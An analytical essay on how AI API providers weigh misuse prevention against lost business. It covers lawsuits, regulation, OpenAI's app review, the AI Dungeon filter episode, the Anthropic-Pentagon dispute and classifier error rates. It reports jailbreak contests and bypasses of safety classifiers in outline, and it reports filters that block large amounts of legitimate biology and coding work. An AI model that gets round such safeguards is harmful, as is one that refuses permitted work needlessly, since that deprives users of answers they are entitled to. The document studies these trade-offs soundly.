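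Open models limit how much misuse a provider can prevent by restricting its customers. If they trail closed models by about four months, refusing a dangerous request may delay a determined user by only that long. But that estimate is of general performance, and an open model can match closed ones on ordinary tasks while lagging in one dangerous skill. Some misusers will also lack the patience or knowledge to set up another model. Evidence that developers on Vercel moved to open models shows that switching is possible, but not how many misusers switch.

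### How much of the harm comes back

Most lawsuits over chatbots so far have concerned harm to the person using the product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that in January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled her case and four others on terms that were not immediately available. By then Character.AI had announced that it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18, giving up part of its audience before any jury had decided these cases. Public criticism may have influenced that decision as much as the lawsuits did.

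The families sued Google even though it did not run the chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, they did so because of its business relationship with Character.AI, which included a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and the founders' return to Google. An API provider usually has a much looser connection to its customers, and the settlement set no precedent. Still, a provider can't safely assume that families will sue only the company that runs the app.

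Several families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a product it runs itself. *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (City News Service, 2026) describes one case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot gave her a schedule for stopping her medicine. They accuse the company of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI responded that it no longer offers that model in ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. No court had ruled on the claims when the report appeared.

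The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide made a different argument in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to intervene. If courts accept such claims, providers that host a model would be responsible for using the controls that hosting gives them. A developer that has published the weights can truthfully say it had no way to see the conversation. Providers would then have a stronger reason to act on what they see, and perhaps also a reason to monitor less.

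The amounts awarded so far are small beside these companies' revenue. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed by Instagram and YouTube as a child (The Nation, *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*). Meta, which owns Instagram, made about $165 million in profit a day in 2025, so the award equals less than an hour of its profit. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and the verdict may make them easier to win if it survives appeal. An API provider deciding on a filter has to consider all the cases that one bad design could produce.

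Harm to strangers probably affects the provider much less often. A family can find a relative's chat history and see which company's product was involved. Somebody who loses money to a scam email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whose. The share s is therefore probably higher for harm to end users than for fraud or hacking, and a profit-seeking provider would protect its own users first.

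Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the very largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. If its model contributed to a disaster costing several trillion dollars, the victims would bear most of the loss whatever a court decided. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's admission that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover such a catastrophe. But the lack of insurance leaves Anthropic bearing more of the medium-sized losses itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them.

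A dangerous model can cost its provider money even if nobody sues. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model at significant expense. Suddenly withdrawing a model would also hurt customers who had built products on it, so caution before release can protect later sales.

### Fines and other government action

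European law sets penalties high enough to matter. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would put the ceiling at about $138 million, and its revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026 would put it above $1 billion. The fine applies when a company breaches its duties under the Act, which for the most powerful models include assessing and reducing serious risks, so a harmful answer does not lead to a fine by itself.

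The Act exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model if they publish the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its architecture. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes from the amount of computing used in training. Developers of the strongest models therefore have the same duty to reduce risks whether they host the models or release them openly, though those who release them openly may find the duty harder to meet after release.

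California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, does not generally distinguish between hosted and open models either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of this size would hardly change a provider's decision about a filter that a large client disliked, but the law may still influence companies because customers and courts can read what they publish.

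Governments can do far more damage by stopping sales. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists several government measures that Anthropic named as business risks. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers until the restrictions were lifted. Fear of such orders would make a provider more careful about the government's wishes, but it would make the provider safer only to the extent that those wishes match the risk of harm.

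### When provider and customer share the work

The analysis so far has considered only the provider's decisions, but its customers also affect how safe their products are. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this as a game between a general developer, such as OpenAI, and a specialist that builds on its model, such as the tutoring company. They ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

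In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then raises safety to some level, and the specialist can raise it further but can't lower it. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level, so customers in this model pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, in which case neither earns anything.

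Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue coefficient is 1. Each unit of safety then brings each company half a unit of revenue. Adding x units of safety costs x², so the marginal cost is 2x, and each company stops when that reaches 0.5, at x = 0.25. Together they give the product 0.5 units of safety. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

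Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. Before the rule, the specialist would still have added only 0.25 if the developer had done less, so the developer would have ended up with a less safe product and less revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the difference, so the developer can add nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist.

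| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The specialist earns just enough under the weak rule to break even and stay in business. The fall in safety from 0.5 to 0.49 is small only because the required level was so close to the old one. By the same formulas, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety, and one just above 0.375 would cut it by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it would carry on as before. A requirement of 0.5 or more can't make the finished product less safe than before.

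In the middle row, the revenue split stays equal. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate it after learning the rule, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is still 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

Requirements on both companies can work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. Neither could have trusted the other to keep a private agreement to do this. Once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. A legal minimum prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

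The paper also reports 49,686 simulated games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mostly at the specialist again lowered safety in some cases, and fairly even requirements on the two companies often left both better off.

The model leaves out misusers, rival developers and victims outside the market, and its regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. The warning that a weak rule for specialists can lead the developer to cut its safety effort applies to safety that the developer already has a commercial reason to provide, such as the more reliable answers that helped to sell InstructGPT. If customers pay nothing extra for a filter against scam emails, the developer in this model has no reason to build one, so a weak rule for specialists can't reduce its effort.

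## Why did providers stop approving each application in advance?

OpenAI set minimum standards for companies that built on GPT-3 without waiting for a regulator to do so. Until late 2022, it reviewed their products before they could launch, a step it called production review. Developers with an API key could experiment first, but according to *Going live*, a chapter of programming guidance from Packt, OpenAI treated an application as live once it served more than five people, even if they were the developer's colleagues. Anyone who went live without approval could lose API access immediately and perhaps permanently.

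### What OpenAI asked

Under the policy OpenAI published in September 2020, reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the proposed use at all, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. In the review form, OpenAI asked developers for a description of no more than five lines, the maximum lengths of user input and model output, a list of safeguards, and a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, presumably so that reviewers could see how the product handled it. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days.

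OpenAI preferred narrow applications. If a product let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, a spammer could use it almost as freely as the API itself without applying to OpenAI. A chatbot that accepts only short mathematics questions is of little use to a spammer. Developers could make a riskier product more acceptable by having a person check the output, restricting who could use it, or limiting the length of inputs and answers. OpenAI did not allow some products even with these safeguards. In February 2021, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2023), it clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts.

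The length limits could be tight. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Confused with the use case guideline*, quoted a rule that OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarising tools if they accepted no more than 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and ran OpenAI's content filter. The developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user entered or to each API call, and concluded from a reply that a tool could perhaps split a 600-token text into four pieces and send them separately. If OpenAI accepted that, the limit made more work for the developer but didn't reduce how much text a user could summarise.

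OpenAI also made exceptions, and one of the best known was for a game. In another thread, *Content Completer requirements library*, developers complained that an established writing tool was producing longer passages than they could get approved. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI mentioned older approvals and "select partners" who were helping the company develop its guidelines.

### AI Dungeon

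Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player typed what a character did or said, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game ran on GPT-2 at first and on GPT-3 from July 2020. Latitude sold a premium subscription. Although the game was very open-ended, OpenAI promoted it as an example of what its technology could do. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI also excused Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most customers to use.

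Many players used the game to write erotic fiction, and from its early months some noticed that it would write children into sexual scenes. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system detected players prompting the game to produce such scenes, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

Latitude gives a different account of how this began in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players. It says it learned of the stories itself and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. Latitude agreed with the new rule but not with the deadline. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude thought it might be shut down. It wrote its own filter in a very short time rather than adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

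The filter worked badly. Players complained that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning, and automatic bans removed people who had done nothing wrong. Latitude says it also had to have staff read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. This angered players who had thought their stories were private, as did a security flaw that had made every story in the game publicly accessible. The player who reported the flaw had analysed 188,000 adventures and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. This crude count gives some idea of how much of the game OpenAI's own filter might have blocked. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

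Some players lost their accounts over text the model had written. Players then found unsuitable material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new version, but the problem persisted, and the company concluded that OpenAI's original model had learned from similar material. OpenAI has never had to answer that claim in detail, but it is plausible, because OpenAI admitted in March 2022 that it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have.

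An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude would now have to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021, later switched its main provider, and rebuilt its software so that it no longer depended on any single provider. In November, OpenAI (2021) banned adult content across the API, saying its system could not yet reliably distinguish acceptable uses from harmful ones.

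OpenAI had no contract with the people playing the game, so it could reach them only by pressuring Latitude. Latitude then had little time to turn a rule that hardly anyone disputed into software and penalties, and the software wrongly flagged people writing about old laptops. Players mostly blamed Latitude, which lost subscriptions and goodwill. OpenAI lost only its share of those sales, and later some of Latitude's business. A provider in that position has too little reason to care about a customer's false positives or to give the customer time to avoid them.

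### What the review had missed

The case also exposed a weakness of production review. A reviewer could see from a short video what a product was meant to do, but could not predict what 20,000 players a day would do with it. OpenAI already knew the game was open-ended and had made an exception for it. By its own account, it discovered the abuse by monitoring traffic.

The lessons that OpenAI published in March 2022 also weakened the case for reviewing each application in advance. OpenAI had seen kinds of misuse it did not expect, and a reviewer who asks about political disinformation will not necessarily notice a tool that suits sellers of dubious medicines. Length limits had proved ineffective, so a cap on output was a poor reason to approve one product and reject another. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on the subject.

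OpenAI had built classifiers to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and was using them on both its training data and its models' output. It said it ended the API waitlist because it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. People could then start experimenting without a wait, but OpenAI still reviewed their applications before launch for almost another year.

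### From approval to enforcement

OpenAI dismantled the review in steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Developers in supported countries can sign up without a wait, but still need approval to launch |
| March 2022 | OpenAI reorganises the process as "App Review", with a simpler form |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers still submit their applications but no longer have to wait for approval |
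| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register applications at all |
| February 2023 | OpenAI combines its rules on applications and on content into one set of usage policies |

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI's rules shifted from mostly covering how developers designed their products to mainly covering what people did with them. The 2023 rules banned uses such as writing malware, political campaigning and giving tailored legal advice that no qualified person had checked, and they required chatbots to tell users they were talking to an AI. If OpenAI found a violation through automated or manual monitoring, it could ask the customer to make changes, and it could suspend or close the account after serious or repeated violations.

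OpenAI says it stopped because it had become better at detecting misuse. The AI Dungeon case and the classifiers support this to some extent, since both suggest that OpenAI could learn more from a product's traffic than from its application form. But neither announcement gave figures for how much misuse the monitoring caught or missed, and in March 2022 OpenAI was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on incidents. Better monitoring also makes a review less necessary, but a review can still stop a harmful product before it hurts anyone, so a company that cared only about safety might have kept both.

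The other explanation is that reviews were slowing OpenAI's growth. By November 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using its platform. If 20,000 of them each submitted one application a year and each review took an hour, the work would require about ten full-time employees, which a company with OpenAI's backing could easily have afforded. The delay probably did more harm than the expense. In *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer who wanted to expand an application reported waiting close to two months before learning from another forum member that OpenAI had abolished the review a month earlier. That wait was far longer than two business days, though a single complaint can't show how long most people waited.

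By then, customers also had alternatives. When a developer asked in *Length of outputs* how the writing service Copy.ai could produce whole blog sections, another replied that several providers had looser rules and that such companies might not be relying on OpenAI alone. Latitude had already switched from OpenAI to another main provider. In posts from the time, OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for developers and keep streamlining the process.

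The two explanations are compatible, since better detection made it less risky to drop the review and growth made it more attractive. The timing suggests that detection alone was not enough, because OpenAI was already citing its progress in November 2021 but kept the review for another year. In the same month that it dropped registration, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. ChatGPT lets anybody generate text from almost any prompt, which OpenAI had told its customers to avoid. Continuing to refuse such products to API customers would have been awkward, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

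Honest developers gained most from the change, because they could launch immediately. Developers with a borderline product took on a new risk, because they might not learn that OpenAI objected until they had built a business on it. When providers enforce their rules after launch, some harm also happens before anyone notices it, and providers have to monitor what customers do, which many customers dislike.

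### A shared standard with few obligations

In June 2022, while OpenAI was still reviewing applications, it published *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a set of joint principles with two other API providers, Cohere and AI21 Labs. Under these principles, providers should ban misuse and enforce the ban, reduce unintended harm, and work with outsiders. This includes testing the limits of their models, documenting known weaknesses such as a tendency to write insecure code, publishing what they learn about misuse, and being decent to the workers who review disturbing output.

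An agreement among competitors could in principle keep customers from leaving for a provider with looser rules, but this one was too weak to do so. The principles called for providers to enforce their usage guidelines, but listed approval before launch only as something enforcement "may include", along with rate limits, filters and monitoring. OpenAI could therefore abandon its review five months later without violating them. The principles also set no minimum level of safety and no penalty for providers that ignored them.

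Anthropic, Google and Microsoft endorsed the effort without becoming co-authors. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on such models, also endorsed it. But he wanted more people from universities, civil society and industry to have a say, and stressed that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. In the version published that June, the providers set the standard for themselves, and each could still decide what to do when a valuable customer objected to a rule.

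### A customer with the power to retaliate

Latitude had to accept OpenAI's rule or find another supplier, but if the US defence department disliked a provider's rule, it could damage the provider's business with other customers.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the terms in force by January 2026. Anthropic allowed the department several uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

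Anthropic could not enforce those two prohibitions from a distance and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. The restrictions were purely contractual. In practice they relied on the department to comply, although a contract would also have given Anthropic grounds to complain or leave if it discovered a violation.

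In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

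The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. It objected to letting a supplier decide, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military could not base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument, particularly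 in wartime, when a dispute about the meaning of a contract could delay an operation. But it also supports choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easier.

Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He was speaking in a negotiation and had reason to make Anthropic look isolated. But on 9 January 2026 he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so any rival that signed under that order would have had to accept it. Employees of two rivals, OpenAI and Google, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

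On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The government normally uses the supply-chain label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

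### What the refusal cost

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and prohibited contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Thubron reported in April, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, that defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in military work. Despite the ban, the department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

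The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The exclusion from contractors' defence work mattered more. Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It had a strong incentive to give a high figure, and no court has awarded damages on that basis. Investors still put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's share offering in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

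This refusal is better evidence about motives than most of what providers say about safety, because Hegseth had told Anthropic what the consequences would be. The company may have doubted that he would carry out the threat, or expected to win in court. It may also have thought that giving way would do more harm to its relations with staff and other customers. But it could not be certain that refusing would work out better, and signing would have been safer for short-term revenue. It could have relied on the department's assurance that it did not want the forbidden uses anyway.

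### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company on one designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law used for that designation. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, but not to impose what she called a secondary boycott through its contractors.

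On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the department an altered version. The government did not have to prove malice. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority also found that the department had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticised it.

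The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Providers train their models to refuse some requests because a written rule alone is hard to enforce. Under this ruling, a customer that wants unrestricted use can treat a provider as a security risk because it has that ability. Any company hoping for defence work now has a reason to build fewer refusals into the models it supplies, and perhaps to ask for fewer restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that the reasoning could apply far beyond AI, for instance to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

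Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

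Until the court decides otherwise, contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop it if the department tells them to. Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic under the September ruling. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That list is broader than the two restrictions over which negotiations had broken down. Michael also said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

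## How strict do providers make their filters, and who pays for mistakes?

Few customers can bargain over restrictions as the Defense Department did. Most encounter them when a safety classifier blocks one of their requests. If the classifier blocks a request by mistake, the customer doesn't get an answer and may stop using the provider. If it allows a dangerous request, someone other than the customer or provider may be harmed.

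### From a score to a block

Developers usually build a safety classifier by training a small model on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each request a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of harm. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks any request that scores above it. Some classifiers also score the answer while the main model is writing it, and stop the answer if the score gets too high.

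A nurse and a poisoner may both ask which dose of a drug is fatal. Their requests look alike, so a classifier gives them similar scores. If the provider lowers the score at which it blocks requests, it blocks more poisoners and more nurses. To block more poisoners without blocking more nurses, it needs a better classifier or more information about who is asking.

Most blocks can be mistakes even when the classifier is very accurate, because harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of 100 million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them blocks 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, it blocks about 100,000 of those.

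| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |

Halving the error rate spares 50,000 people, but 98% of the blocks are still wrong. The rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for there to be as many correct blocks as mistaken ones. The share of correct blocks also depends on how common misuse is. If 100,000 of the requests were harmful, about half of the blocks made by the classifier in the first row would be correct.

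A provider may still want to block a request that is probably harmless. Call the probability of harm p, the damage from answering a harmful request H, and the provider's loss from blocking a legitimate one c. As before, s is the share of the damage that comes back to the provider. On profit alone, it should block the request if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × c

If a provider would bear $1,000 of the damage from answering a harmful request and lose $1 by mistakenly blocking a harmless one, it should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it would bear only $10 of the damage, the threshold rises to about 9%. This difference is one reason to filter questions about nerve gas far more strictly than insults.

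As with lost sales, c leaves out most of what the customer loses. If the answer was worth $50 to the customer and the mistake costs the provider $1, the customer bears the remaining $49.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many example requests and answers based on these rules, then used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

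Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method to get a model guarded by its prototype filters to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with ordinary users, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. In a public trial that February, however, one entrant found a single method that worked on all eight of Anthropic's questions.

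Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, greatly reduced the computation the filters need in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Their final system screens every exchange with a simple check that reuses calculations the main model has already made. It sends the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier that needs more computation. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

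For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and recorded what it would have blocked. They compared it with three other designs.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per million test attempts | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
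| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, a cheap one first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertised the final figure of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% it reported in 2025. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third. The final system also flagged slightly more requests than the two designs before it, so its clearest advantage is lower cost. It also looks safer, but the failure rates for the last three systems are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses, respectively.

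The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate. But if misuse is as rare as in the example above, nearly all of those refusals were mistakes.

The average rate of wrongful blocking can also differ greatly from the rate a particular customer experiences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. If one request in a thousand were advanced chemistry, wrongly blocking 26% of those would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A provider could therefore truthfully report a tiny average while customers asking these questions lost about a quarter of their answers. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same protection, but they cost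 more to run.

### What a cheaper filter changes

The hypothetical filter described earlier paid for itself only if the provider would otherwise have borne more than 25% of the $20 million of harm it prevented. If its running cost fell as steeply as Anthropic's did, from 23.7% of computing to 1%, it would drop from $3 million a year to about $130,000. If greater precision also halved the $2 million in lost sales, the filter would pay for itself once the provider bore about 6% of the harm. Filtering might then be profitable even for some misuse that mostly hurts strangers.

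Customers won't necessarily see fewer blocks as a result, because a provider can filter more subjects, or lower its blocking thresholds until customers are about as annoyed as before.

Fable 5 shows how much a provider may choose to block. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June launch announcement, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, and it can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05% because one session may contain many requests and these filters covered far more subjects.

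Anthropic knew that many of the blocks would be wrong. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it wrote that it deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are likely benign, and that it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its published rules sort cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
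- High-risk work that defenders also do, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), which Anthropic blocks until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- Lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider this very worrying, but still blocks a large fraction of it.
- Benign work, including debugging and taking malware apart to study it, where any block is probably a mistake.

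A strict filter can also bring in revenue by letting a provider release a model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad block let programmers use Fable 5 sooner but left biologists with answers from a weaker model.

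By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier blocked about 85% fewer biology requests and still generally caught harmful and risky research requests. Most of the biology requests blocked at launch were therefore acceptable under Anthropic's later rules. The classifier now usually allowed questions about lab results or symptoms, but it still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

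In June, export restrictions took Fable 5 off the market after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then tightened its cybersecurity filter with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the new filter probably prevented little misuse. But Fable 5 was off the market, so the company had an obvious commercial reason to accept more false positives if that would satisfy the government.

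### Refusing, warning or switching models

The harm from wrongly flagging a request also depends on what the provider does next. It can refuse the request, or answer it and warn the customer, as OpenAI does by email before it cuts off an organisation. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to pass most flagged requests to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time, and to tell the user.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces c, the provider's cost of a mistaken block, because a weaker answer is usually better than none. If that cost falls from $1 to 20 cents, and the provider would still bear $1,000 of the damage from misuse, the threshold for blocking falls from about 0.1% to 0.02%. The provider can then justify blocking requests that are a fifth as likely to be harmful. This may partly explain why Anthropic could make its safety margin so large. The calculation assumes that the weaker model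 gives a misuser no useful help, which is more plausible for designing a new virus than for finding a simple software flaw.

Rerouting can still inconvenience users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers two later models that work in a similar way. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the same earlier message may trigger the filter again.

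Unless API customers have set up the switch, their software receives a notice that the model stopped, and the end user may get no answer. A company that builds a product on the API therefore has to plan for the provider's mistakes.

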